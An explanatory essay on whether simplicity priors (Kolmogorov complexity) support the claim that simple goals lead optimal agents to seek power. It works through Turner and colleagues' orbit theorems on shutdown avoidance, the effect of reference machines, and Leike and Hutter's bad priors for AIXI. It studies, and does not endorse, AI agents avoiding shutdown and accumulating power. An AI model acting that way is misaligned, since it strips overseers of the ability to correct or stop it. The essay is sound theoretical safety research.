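# How the reference machine and the state encoding affect claims that simple goals favour power-seeking

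## What a simplicity-weighted claim about power-seeking says

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An agent that fetches coffee and an agent that makes paperclips both do better if nobody switches them off, and both can use money, information and computing time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates and observes that many, perhaps all, of the usual examples of these shared goals are forms of power.

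The hypothesis is about what most goals have in common, so "most" needs a definition. One option is to count every possible goal equally. Another is to give more weight to goals with short descriptions, on the grounds that designers and training processes are more likely to produce them. The second option leads to the claim that an agent will probably seek power if its goal is drawn at random, with simple goals more probable than complicated ones. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a description can mention only things the language has words for.

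### A robot with an off switch

The formal work on this question uses Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends in that state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy for R has the highest expected discounted total reward.

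A simple example is a robot with three states: Dock, Workshop and Off. From Dock or Workshop, it can stay put, move to the other, or shut down. It cannot leave Off. The robot starts in Dock, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0 for Dock, 1 for Workshop and 3 for Off. Going to Workshop and staying there earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while shutting down earns 27, so the optimal policy shuts the robot down. Swapping the rewards of Workshop and Off swaps the totals. Here the optimal policy always goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

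The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its values among the states. Here the orbit has six members.

| Dock | Workshop | Off | Best first move from Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Shut down |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Shut down |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Go to Workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Go to Workshop |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Stay in Dock |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Stay in Dock |

Four of the six keep the robot running, and any three distinct numbers would give the same split.

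### The orbit result

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the futures open to the agent after action a contain a copy of those open after action b, meaning that some exchange of states turns every b-future into an a-future. Action a then offers more options, and, given some conditions on how the two sets of futures overlap, at least as many members of every orbit favour a over b as favour b over a.

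The proof applies the exchange of states to each reward function that favours b. Each result favours a, and no two reward functions give the same result, so at least as many reward functions favour a as favour b. For the robot, the exchange swaps Workshop and Off. It maps the two shutdown rows of the table to the two Workshop rows, and the two remaining Dock rows also favour staying on. Turner and colleagues derived a corollary about shutdown for agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to settle in any one particular state, and a shut-down agent can never leave its state, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions on the game's screens favour not dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

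The same work defines a measure called POWER. For a state s it is the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from s:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [optimal value at s − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, and the factor in front converts the discounted total to a per-step figure. If each of the robot's three rewards is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 3/4 at Dock and at Workshop (the expected maximum of three draws) and 1/2 at Off. An action is POWER-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

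Actions that lead to more POWER are usually, but not always, more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues built an environment in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and the alternative to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. It is therefore safer to define a power-seeking reward function as one for which the best action in a given situation is the one that keeps more options open. The standard example is avoiding shutdown.

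In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and derived similar tendencies for a broad class of decision procedures. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems still do not establish the strong form of instrumental convergence that arguments for existential risk require.

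### From all rewards to simple ones

An orbit count weights every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues compare this to voting, and note in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Equal weighting hardly matters with three states, but it matters a great deal when the states are Pac-Man screens. A reward for each dot eaten takes a line or two of code, while a typical permutation of it rewards screens with nothing in common and can only be written as an enormous list, which nobody would specify. If the power-seeking majority of an orbit consists mostly of such lists, it is poor evidence about the agents people will build.

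Tarsney makes the underlying assumption explicit by modelling ignorance about an agent's goals as a probability distribution under which any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations. A simplicity weighting lacks this symmetry, because a permuted goal usually takes longer to describe than the original. The orbit result applies to whole distributions over reward functions, so at least half of the permuted versions of a simplicity weighting favour keeping options open. But the unpermuted version, which is the one of interest, may not be among them, so the orbit result alone does not show that simple goals favour keeping options open.

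The need to restrict utility functions is another reason to consider simplicity. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks that history above all others. Saying that an agent maximises a utility function therefore excludes nothing until someone restricts which functions are allowed, and a preference for simple ones is an obvious restriction to try.

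*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) also mentions some empirical support, from experiments in which simpler functions received higher prior probability. Simplicity was measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is roughly how far a standard compression method can shrink a string. Carlsmith cautions that the theoretical version, "shorter programs get more probability", is in a sense true of any distribution over an infinite list of programs. Only finitely many programs can have a probability above any given threshold, so all sufficiently long ones must have little. A simplicity weighting adds a particular rate at which probability declines with program length, measured in a particular programming language.

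### Description length and the simplicity prior

The usual way to make "short to describe" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's programs if it first receives a description of that machine. Choose one universal machine U as the reference machine (in effect, choose a programming language). The description length of an object x is then

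K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x.

A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. A counting argument in the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows that more than three quarters of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than two bits. A reward function on finitely many states can be written as a finite table if a program can print its values, so it has a description length once each state has a code.

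The simplicity prior gives a reward function R the probability 2^−K(R), so each extra bit of description halves it. These numbers must not add up to more than one, and that takes some care. If every string of bits could count as a program, there would be 2^n programs of length n, each with weight 2^−n. Every length would then contribute a total of one and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Ray Solomonoff's original proposal of the 1960s, which summed the weights of all programs for x, ran into this trouble. The repair, due to Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin in the 1970s, is to admit only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. The sum is then at most one. (It also turns out that summing over all programs for x, and counting only the shortest, give the same answer up to a constant factor.)

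With this prior, the claim about power-seeking becomes a comparison between the sum of 2^−K(R) over the power-seeking reward functions and the same sum over the reward functions whose best action gives up options. The permutation argument above puts a lower bound on the first sum in terms of the second, though the bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the permutation.

### The invariance theorem

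K has a subscript, and another machine V gives other lengths. The standard reply is the invariance theorem: for any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove it, let q be the shortest program for x on V, so q is K_V(x) bits long. Since U is universal, it has a compiler s, a program that reads whatever follows it as a program for V and runs it. Let b be the length of s in bits. When U is given s followed by q, it outputs x. This input is b + K_V(x) bits long, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b. The same compiler works for every x, so b does not depend on x. Swapping U and V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b′, where b′ is the length of a compiler that runs programs for U on V. The constant c is the larger of b and b′.

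"Suitable" excludes some odd universal machines. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* describe one that accepts programs only in unary, as a row of 1s whose count encodes the program. Program lengths on that machine grow exponentially, so no constant bounds their difference from lengths on a suitable machine.

The same notes treat c as irrelevant because it doesn't matter for long enough strings. That is right for the problems the theory was developed for. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) considers a predictor that starts from the simplicity prior and then observes data from some environment μ. Its total expected error over an endless run is at most K(μ) × ln 2. A change of machine with c = 100 can raise that bound by about 69 in total, however long the run, so the effect of the choice of machine on predictions fades as data accumulate. A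 claim about which goals an agent will probably have uses the same prior but no subsequent data, so any error introduced by the choice of machine is never corrected.

The objects may also be short, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large and matters greatly for short strings. The robot has eight reward functions with values 0 and 1, so three bits are enough to identify one. Any realistic compiler is far longer than three bits, so the theorem does not usefully limit how another machine might rank the eight functions.

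### What c bits do to a probability

The prior is exponential in length, so a difference of c bits in length can change a probability by a factor of up to 2^c. The odds between two groups of reward functions can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c), since descriptions in one group may get c bits longer while those in the other get c bits shorter. Suppose that on machine U the power-seeking group has 99 times the weight of its rival, or 99% of their combined weight. The last column gives the lowest share that the theorem allows the power-seeking group on machine V.

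| c | Probability of one reward function changes by up to | Odds between two groups change by up to | 99% could fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 96% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 0.009% |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.6 × 10^60 | about 6 × 10^−57 % |

These figures are upper bounds, and the theorem doesn't show that any pair of machines produces shifts this large. Still, a hundred bits is a reasonable figure. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that reasonable machines should give estimates that agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". That is close agreement about the complexity of a novel or a genome, but hardly any agreement about a ratio of probabilities. Saying that two machines agree on such a ratio "up to a constant factor" is empty unless someone bounds the constant, because any two positive numbers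 agree up to some constant factor.

### Renaming states and changing what a reward can mention

The other choice in the claim is how to represent the states, and here two quite different operations go under the name of re-encoding.

One way to change the state encoding is to relabel the states reversibly. Suppose the codes for Dock, Workshop and Off are 01, 10 and 00, and we swap the last two. Each reward function can still be written in the new codes. Putting a short translator in front of a program for it in the old codes gives a program in the new codes, and a second translator does the reverse. By the compiler argument, a relabelling therefore acts like a change of reference machine. It changes a reward function's complexity by at most a constant, which is the length of the longer translator plus a few bits to join the pieces. Hutter proves the corresponding result for priors, that a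 simple reversible relabelling changes the simplicity prior only by a constant factor.

That factor can still matter. Suppose "reward 1 in state 00, otherwise 0" is five bits shorter than "reward 1 in state 10, otherwise 0". With the original codes, the goal of being off is 32 times as probable as the goal of being in the workshop. Exchanging the codes reverses that ratio, so the odds change by a factor of 1,024. Translators can also be long. There are only six ways to shuffle three labels, but specifying an arbitrary shuffle of a thousand takes about 8,500 bits.

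The other operation merges states, splits them, or adds something to them. Merging Dock and Workshop into a single state, On, eliminates the reward function that gives 1 in Workshop and 0 in Dock, because no program can compute it from On and Off alone. The invariance theorem doesn't apply here because it relates two description lengths of the same object, and this reward function has no description length after the merge.

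Orbit counts depend on how the states are encoded, even when the robot and its switch stay the same. If On and Off are the only states, there are two ways to assign them two different values, and the share of the orbit that favours staying on drops from two thirds to a half. If there are instead two On states, and Off is split into ten states according to which of ten warning lights the robot chooses to leave on as it powers down, then ten of the twelve states are shutdown states, and five sixths of every orbit with distinct values favours shutdown.

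*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates a version of this problem familiar to statisticians. An early record of ravens distinguishes only black birds from non-black ones, and a later record distinguishes black, white and coloured birds. Spreading belief evenly over the possible proportions gives different expectations about black ravens in the two cases. The simplicity prior is attractive partly because it is supposed to do better. In a separate result supporting this, Hutter shows that if a short program maps each fine-grained hypothesis to a coarse one, the total probability of the fine-grained hypotheses that map to any coarse one equals the coarse one's probability, up to a constant factor.

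For rewards, however, someone has to supply the map. One could send each reward function on Dock, Workshop and Off to a reward function on On and Off by giving On the better of the Dock and Workshop values. This preserves the robot's choice about shutdown, since a running robot can choose either place. But the map depends on how the robot can move, and it replaces the original goal with one that matches it on a single decision. The guarantee also still holds only up to a constant factor, which is what caused the problem with relabelling. Adding information to the state raises the same difficulty. If the state includes a log of the agent's past actions, a reward function can favour having pressed a particular button, whatever happened next, and the old encoding had no comparable reward function.

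## A lower bound from permuting rewards, and the size of its constant

The orbit result relies on swapping states, which turns any reward function that favours closing off options into one that favours keeping them open. In June 2021 Alexander Turner, who had led the work on that result, observed that a program can perform this swap. If a short program computes a reward function that makes the robot shut down, a somewhat longer program can compute the same values and swap two of them, producing a reward function that keeps the robot running. If the swap is short to describe, the second reward function can't be enormously less probable than the first under a simplicity prior.

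Turner argued against the hope that power-seeking goals are so contorted that any reasonably simple way of choosing a goal would avoid them. Turner's analogy was a Minesweeper board on which, for every tile, either the tile or its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. If a short program picks a safe tile, then a program that calls it and swaps the two coordinates picks a mine and is only a few bits longer.

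### The proof, and where the machine comes in

Take a situation in which one action keeps more options open than another. Let NPS (for "non-power-seeking") be the set of computable reward functions for which the option-closing action is strictly best, and PS the set for which keeping options open is strictly best. Reward functions that are indifferent, such as one that gives every state the same value, belong to neither set. Let φ be the exchange of states. Turner's theorem is that on any reference machine U,

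P_U(PS) ≥ 2^−(K_U(φ) + O(1)) × P_U(NPS).

P_U is the total weight of a set under the simplicity prior, K_U(φ) is the description length of the exchange, and O(1) is a number of bits that is the same for every reward function. The proof has five steps, and the first two use the argument behind the orbit result.

1. Applying φ to any reward function R in NPS gives a reward function φR in PS.
2. No two reward functions become the same one under φ, so P_U(PS) is at least the sum of P_U(φR) over all R in NPS.
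3. A program can compute φR by running the shortest program for R, running the shortest program for φ, and moving the values accordingly. Hence K_U(φR) ≤ K_U(R) + K_U(φ) + g, where g is the length of the code that joins the pieces.
4. Each extra bit halves the weight, so P_U(φR) ≥ 2^−(K_U(φ) + g) × P_U(R).
5. The factor in step 4 is the same for every R, so adding up over NPS gives the theorem.

The first two steps don't involve the reference machine, because step 1 is a fact about the environment and step 2 holds for any weighting. The machine first matters at step 3, where every length is a length on U, and two of those lengths, K_U(φ) and g, appear in the final factor. The theorem therefore holds on every machine, but its constant depends on the machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine can increase K_U(φ) by up to c bits, which by itself can shrink the guaranteed fraction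 by a factor of 2^c.

Suppose that "1 in Off, 0 elsewhere" takes 20 bits on some machine, the swap of Workshop and Off takes 10, and the joining code takes 5. Then "1 in Workshop, 0 elsewhere" takes at most 35 bits, and its weight is at least 2^−15, or 1/32,768, of the first reward's weight. The true ratio could be close to 1, because a program that names Workshop directly may also be about 20 bits long.

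Among the reward functions that favour one side or the other, the theorem guarantees those favouring power-seeking a share of at least 1/(1 + 2^C), where C is the whole constant, K_U(φ) + g. This bound is about one in a thousand for C = 10, and would be only a half even if C were zero. So however short the description of φ is, this argument can't establish that a simple goal will *probably* favour keeping options open.

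Turner gave two reasons why he could not prove the stronger claim that PS has at least as much weight as NPS. Some universal machines might make non-power-seeking reward functions particularly short to express. The proof also relies on a single exchange, so it does not account for how many more options the power-seeking action offers.

Because of that second limitation, the bound loses almost all of the asymmetry that made the orbit result interesting. For the robot, the orbit count favours staying on by two to one. But swapping Workshop and Off also turns every reward function that is highest in Workshop into one that is highest in Off, and swapping Dock and Off does the same for Dock. The same five steps then give lower bounds on the weight of shutdown in terms of the weight of each way of staying on. These bounds are about as strong as Turner's.

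### Which environments have a suitable exchange

The theorem's conditions come from two results by Turner and colleagues. Both results require φ to be an involution, meaning that it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, so applying it twice changes nothing.

One of the results holds at every discount rate but requires two strong conditions. The exchange must match step by step every possible future after the option-closing action with a future after the other action. The agent must also have no third action that leads to any of the states involved. The robot in Dock fails the second condition because it can return to Dock after visiting Workshop and can also stay there.

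The other result concerns agents that maximise long-run average reward, and compares only the fractions of time an agent can end up spending in each state. The robot qualifies here because swapping Workshop and Off turns "all the time in Off" into "all the time in Workshop".

Turner and colleagues say the symmetries needed for the first result are hard to satisfy, and they warn that irregular randomness in an environment can also make the second result hard to apply. Ofer, a commenter who examined the proofs at length, gave the example of a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. Dying immediately always leads to the same final screen, but staying alive never guarantees a particular final screen, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. Permuting states can't turn a certainty into a spread of probabilities, so the required φ doesn't exist and the simplicity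 theorem doesn't apply.

### The environment inside the constant

Turner at first presented the constant as small and independent of the environment, reasoning that a program can find φ by brute force, checking whether each permutation of the states meets the theorem's conditions. The search procedure is the same for every environment, so its length looked like a fixed overhead.

But the search can't check a permutation without knowing which states lead to which. The environment is an input to the program, and description length has to include the inputs. Turner's correction explained why: if inputs were free, any string at all would be nearly free, since a program that copies its input will print the string once somebody supplies it. With the environment E included, the search shows only that

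K_U(φ) ≤ K_U(E) + length of the search code + a few bits.

The more complicated the environment, the smaller the fraction that this argument guarantees.

When someone asked whether results of this kind would survive replacing a uniform prior with a Kolmogorov prior, Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the orbit result, replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He reasoned that each reward function that closes off options has many power-seeking counterparts, each more complex by at most a small constant. Ofer objected that this constant is the length of a program containing a representation of the whole environment and the logic for checking permutations. Even for a very simple environment, that length is well over 100 bits, and 2^−100 is about 8 × 10^−31.

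Shah agreed and retracted the claim. He still thought similar results were likely to hold in practice, though the case for them was weaker and the effect probably smaller. Ofer concluded only that the proof gave no reason to think the power-seeking reward functions were more than 2^−100 times as probable as their rivals, though they might well be.

A program that searches for φ needs the hundred bits, but K_U(φ) is the length of the *shortest* program for φ. If the option-closing action is shutdown and the agent maximises average reward, a program can skip the search and swap Off with one other reachable state in which the agent can stay. It only has to name the two states, and needs no information about how the environment works. Each name takes about log₂ n bits if there are n states, so the two names take about 20 bits in total for a thousand states and 40 for a million, plus the code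 for the swap.

This is better than Ofer's figure but still not good, since a factor of 2^−40 is already below one in a trillion. The names can also be much longer or shorter than these averages. In a game with 200 dots, an arbitrary pattern of eaten and uneaten dots takes 200 bits to specify, while "no dots left" takes very few. The number of bits needed to describe the exchange therefore depends on which states have short names, which depends partly on the state encoding. When the choice is between two large regions of an environment rather than between shutdown and everything else, φ has to pair up many states at once, and the search may be the shortest way to describe it.

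### Adding up many exchanges

Turner expected the true weight of PS to exceed the bound by several orders of magnitude. One argument was that the proof counts power-seeking reward functions only when they arise by permuting other ones, whereas programs can also compute them directly. The Workshop example showed that this is correct. The weight these direct programs add depends on their length on the chosen machine, which the permutation argument gives no information about.

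The other argument was that the proof uses one permutation when a great many would work. For any reward function, at least half of all permutations produce a version that favours the power-seeking action at least weakly, and Turner thought it implausible that all of these permutations would be complex. After the correction, Turner left this open as a possible way to rescue the result. Turner and colleagues had earlier raised, but not answered, the similar question of whether the incentives to seek power are more pronounced when their theorem holds for a million involutions than when it holds for one.

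Suppose an agent can shut down by going to a state called Off, or go to any of N other states, and can stay wherever it goes. If all the rewards are different, Off has the highest reward in 1/(N + 1) of the members of an orbit, so the share of the orbit that favours staying on approaches one as N grows. Swapping Off with each of the other states gives N different permutations.

Under a simplicity prior, however, a program that uses one of these exchanges has to specify which one, as Ofer pointed out to Shah. Specifying one of N exchanges takes about log₂ N bits, which divides the weight of each resulting reward function by about N. There are N such functions, so their total weight is about the same as if there were only one exchange.

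| Other states, N | Share of orbit that favours staying on | Bits to pick one exchange | N × 2^−bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 20 | 0.95 |

Let s be the length of everything else in the program, including the code that performs the swap. Each exchange guarantees a fraction 2^−(s + log₂ N) of the weight of NPS, and the N fractions add up to 2^−s. This lower bound therefore doesn't depend on N, even though a million exchanges make a very large difference to the orbit count. Shah's amended claim was that each counterpart requires a small constant plus on the order of log N extra bits, which would leave power-seeking at worst a little less probable than its alternative. That would follow if s were small, but Ofer's reply about the 100 bits was a reason to think it is not.

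Some permutations certainly have shorter programs than average, so Turner was right that they can't all be complex. But only a few can have short programs, because the weights of self-delimiting programs add up to at most one, as the last section explained. The guaranteed fractions, summed over all permutations, therefore can't exceed 2^−g, where g is again the length of the joining code. The few simple permutations might bring the bound near that ceiling, which is below one.

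Counting permutations also overstates the number of distinct reward functions when values repeat. A thousand states have about 4 × 10^2567 permutations, but a reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 in all the others has an orbit of only a thousand members, because shuffling the zeros changes nothing. Reward functions that people can describe briefly often repeat values, so the permutation count is often far larger than the orbit for the reward functions to which the prior gives most weight.

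### What a non-zero probability is worth

The theorem implies that power-seeking reward functions have positive probability on every machine, so long as NPS does. This can be shown without a permutation argument, because every computable reward function has some program and therefore some weight, so a single power-seeking example is enough. The theorem adds a limit on how far the probability of PS can fall below that of NPS, and the constant determines how strong that limit is.

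Thorstad objects that permutation results in general reveal little about how any given agent will behave, because an agent maximises its own values, not a permuted version of them. He suggests that the results are most naturally read as being about luck, in that an agent whose values favour shutdown could easily have had permuted values that don't. The simplicity theorem provides one measure of "easily", the number of extra bits in the description, and by that measure reward functions 100 bits apart are not close.

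However, the number of bits needed to describe φ may be the wrong measure of how easily things go wrong. Turner suggested that it is often, though not always, reasonable to treat φ as a way somebody might misspecify a reward. An engineer can accidentally swap two sensors, for example, even if the swap takes many bits to describe. But then the argument depends on how engineers make mistakes and no longer uses the simplicity prior.

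Turner also noted an odd consequence of the bound being nearly tight. If PS had only a tiny fraction of the weight of NPS, then applying φ to the whole prior would produce a prior that overwhelmingly favours power-seeking. Exchanging the codes of the states, as in the last section, has this effect.

A large constant does little harm when the theorem is used to compare power-seeking goals with much more complicated ones. A commenter proposed using it to compare them with goals that humans would endorse, on the assumption that endorsed goals are much more complicated. Suppose the simplest endorsed goal is D bits longer than the simplest reward function in NPS. The theorem supplies a power-seeking reward function that is at most C bits longer than that simplest function. If D is 20 and C is 15, the power-seeking function is at least 2^5 = 32 times as probable as the simplest endorsed goal. If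 D is thousands of bits, a constant of a few hundred doesn't change which is more probable, and neither does a change of reference machine that shifts each length by a few hundred bits.

Turner found the conclusion plausible but thought the argument needed more work. He pointed out that the starting point can't be the simplest reward function. That function is probably constant, so it makes every action equally good and stays the same under any permutation. The comparison also doesn't answer the original question, because it compares power-seeking goals with complicated ones rather than with simple goals that favour shutdown. An endorsed goal may also favour keeping options open.

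### Turner's later assessment

Turner has since rejected most of the 2021 work's supposed implications for AI, for reasons that have little to do with the constant. In a note of May 2023, Turner still called the narrow technical claims correct but judged them practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and because a reward function in reinforcement learning usually determines how training updates the network and is not a goal that the trained system adopts. By 2024 Turner no longer endorsed the work and singled out its speculation as wrong, including the suggestion that similar symmetry arguments might explain why deceptive behaviour would be prevalent in AI systems.

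Turner made a related concession to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. Turner disagreed at the time but later called that a serious error. Turner still thought the theorems had interesting implications for utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses for planning. Applying a simplicity prior to those would mean measuring description length in the agent's own concepts, which may differ from the states a designer wrote down.

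## Reference machines built to reverse the verdict

Turner gave only a lower bound, partly because some universal machines might make option-closing goals especially short to express. Such machines are easy to build.

### A machine with short programs for shutdown

The construction starts with any reference machine U that accepts self-delimiting programs, and a whole number k. A new machine, V, reads its input bit by bit. If V reads a 0 before the kth 1, it outputs the reward function "1 in Off, 0 elsewhere" and stops. After k ones, V runs the rest of the input as a program for U.

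With k = 3, the programs 0, 10 and 110 all output the shutdown reward, and 111 followed by p does whatever p does on U. No valid program is the beginning of another, and V can run everything that U can. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) state the invariance theorem for any two universal machines with self-delimiting programs, so the theorem applies to V.

The k short programs have lengths 1, 2, …, k, so their weights add to 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^−k = 1 − 2^−k. Every other program begins with k ones, so together they weigh at most 2^−k.

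| k | Shutdown reward's share of the prior, at least | Bits added to every other description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 20 |

The table uses a simplicity prior that adds up the weights of all programs for a reward function. If only the shortest program counts instead, the shutdown reward has weight 1/2 from the program 0, and all other reward functions together have at most 2^−k. For k = 10, the shutdown reward's share is 99.8%.

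The shares don't depend on U. With k = 10, power-seeking reward functions have at most 0.1% of the weight on V, even if they have 99.99% on U. Yet no description grows by more than ten bits, less than two characters of ordinary text. Turner's lower bound still holds on V, where describing the swap of states takes ten more bits.

A machine W can be built the same way, except that the k short programs output "1 in Workshop, 0 elsewhere". On W, at least 99.9% of the prior favours keeping the robot running. Suppose each of the two rewards takes 20 bits on U. Then the shutdown reward takes 1 bit on V and 30 on W, the Workshop reward takes 30 on V and 1 on W, and every other reward function has the same length on both. So only two reward functions differ in length between V and W, each by 29 bits, but a simple goal will probably favour shutdown on V and keeping the robot running on W.

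Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* why the invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. If we fix two machines first, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequences get longer. But if we choose the machines after fixing a particular sequence, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything". The second case applies here because the machine was chosen after the shutdown reward.

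Sterkenburg also presents a theorem that, for predictors of bit sequences, choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for a mixture of hypotheses. On that account, choosing the machine is no more objective than choosing the prior it is supposed to supply.

### How far a change of machine can move the odds

There is a limit to such reversals, and it depends on two compilers. Let c₁ be the length of the compiler that runs U's programs on V, and c₂ the length of the compiler that runs V's programs on U. For every reward function R,

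K_V(R) ≤ K_U(R) + c₁ and K_U(R) ≤ K_V(R) + c₂.

Each extra bit halves a weight, so

2^−c₁ × P_U(R) ≤ P_V(R) ≤ 2^c₂ × P_U(R).

The factors are the same for every R, so the inequalities still hold when we add up over all the power-seeking reward functions (PS), or over all those that favour giving up options (NPS). The odds of power-seeking on V are P_V(PS)/P_V(NPS). They are lowest if PS loses the full factor of 2^c₁ while NPS gains the full factor of 2^c₂, and highest if the reverse happens. A change of machine therefore multiplies or divides the odds by at most 2^(c₁ + c₂). (The limit of 2^(2c) given earlier counts the longer compiler twice.)

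Suppose the odds of power-seeking on U are 1,000 to 1.

| c₁ + c₂ | Lowest possible odds on the other machine | Lowest possible share for power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 31 to 1 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.98 to 1 | 49.4% |
| 20 | 1 to 1,049 | 0.095% |
| 29 | 1 to 537,000 | 0.0002% |

The inequality rules out a reversal of the majority only if the two compilers total less than log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If each compiler is 100 bits long, the odds on U would have to exceed 2^200 to 1, or about 1.6 × 10^60 to 1, to rule out a reversal.

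A compiler's length is only an upper limit on how much description lengths change. On V with k = 10, the largest increase is 10 bits and the largest decrease is 19 bits, for the shutdown reward, which goes from 20 bits to 1. If only shortest programs count, these figures can replace c₁ and c₂, which gives the last row of the table. V would reach the limit in that row if the shutdown reward had all of the NPS weight on U, because PS would shrink by a factor of 2^10 and NPS would grow by a factor of 2^19. So no general argument based only on the sizes of these changes can give a better limit.

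Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, derive a parallel result for priors over environments that generate data. If two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, switching machines changes the probability of any environment by a factor of at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in the environment's description length, and the other from normalising the probabilities to sum to one.

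Li and Teng study a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. If the predictor's average loss in training is within η bits of the best possible, its average excess error in the test is at most of the order of c + 4^c × η. For c = 10, the second term is about a million times η. They stress that the guarantee keeps the same form when the machine changes, but warn that the constants may be large because they depend exponentially on the compiler. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, similarly notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the bounds on prediction error arbitrarily large.

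### Leike and Hutter's bad priors

Earlier work on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also used deliberately bad reference machines. AIXI starts with a universal prior over computable environments, which produce its observations and rewards, and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether AIXI behaves well whatever the reference machine, and they describe their results as "entirely negative".

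These constructions use a lemma about mixing. Let ξ be a universal mixture, meaning a weighted average of all the environments in the class with a positive weight for each, and let ρ be any single environment in the class. Then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture for any rational numbers q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 with q + q′ ≤ 1. A universal prior can therefore put 99.9% of its weight on a single environment, because the remaining 0.1% still gives every environment some weight.

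The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose there are two possible actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads m extra bits before each program, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the old machine. All patterns of flips have the same weight, so for every program that rewards action 0 there is an equally long one that rewards action 1. The agent's actions then make no difference to what it expects during those m steps, so every policy is optimal and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

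The *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For a computable policy π, a small number ε, and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior puts weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. Since ξ has ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight, departing from π can bring at most that much expected reward, which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so.

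Experience doesn't correct this, because ν and ξ make identical predictions until the agent departs from π, and it never does. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI with this prior will do the same and score 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. So the reference machine's influence on an agent's actions can last indefinitely even as data keep arriving, although its influence on a passive predictor fades. One exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead, which still succeeds at sequence prediction because future punishment doesn't matter to it.

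Leike and Hutter then examined the intelligence measure from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If AIXI instead uses a dogmatic prior and the measure stays the same, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

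They also listed upper limits on the compiler lengths. In the table below, every K, including K(U) for U itself, is a description length measured on U. The last row gives the corresponding figures for the shutdown machine V.

| Machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
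| Shutdown machine V | K(U) + K(k) + K(shutdown reward) + O(1) | k |

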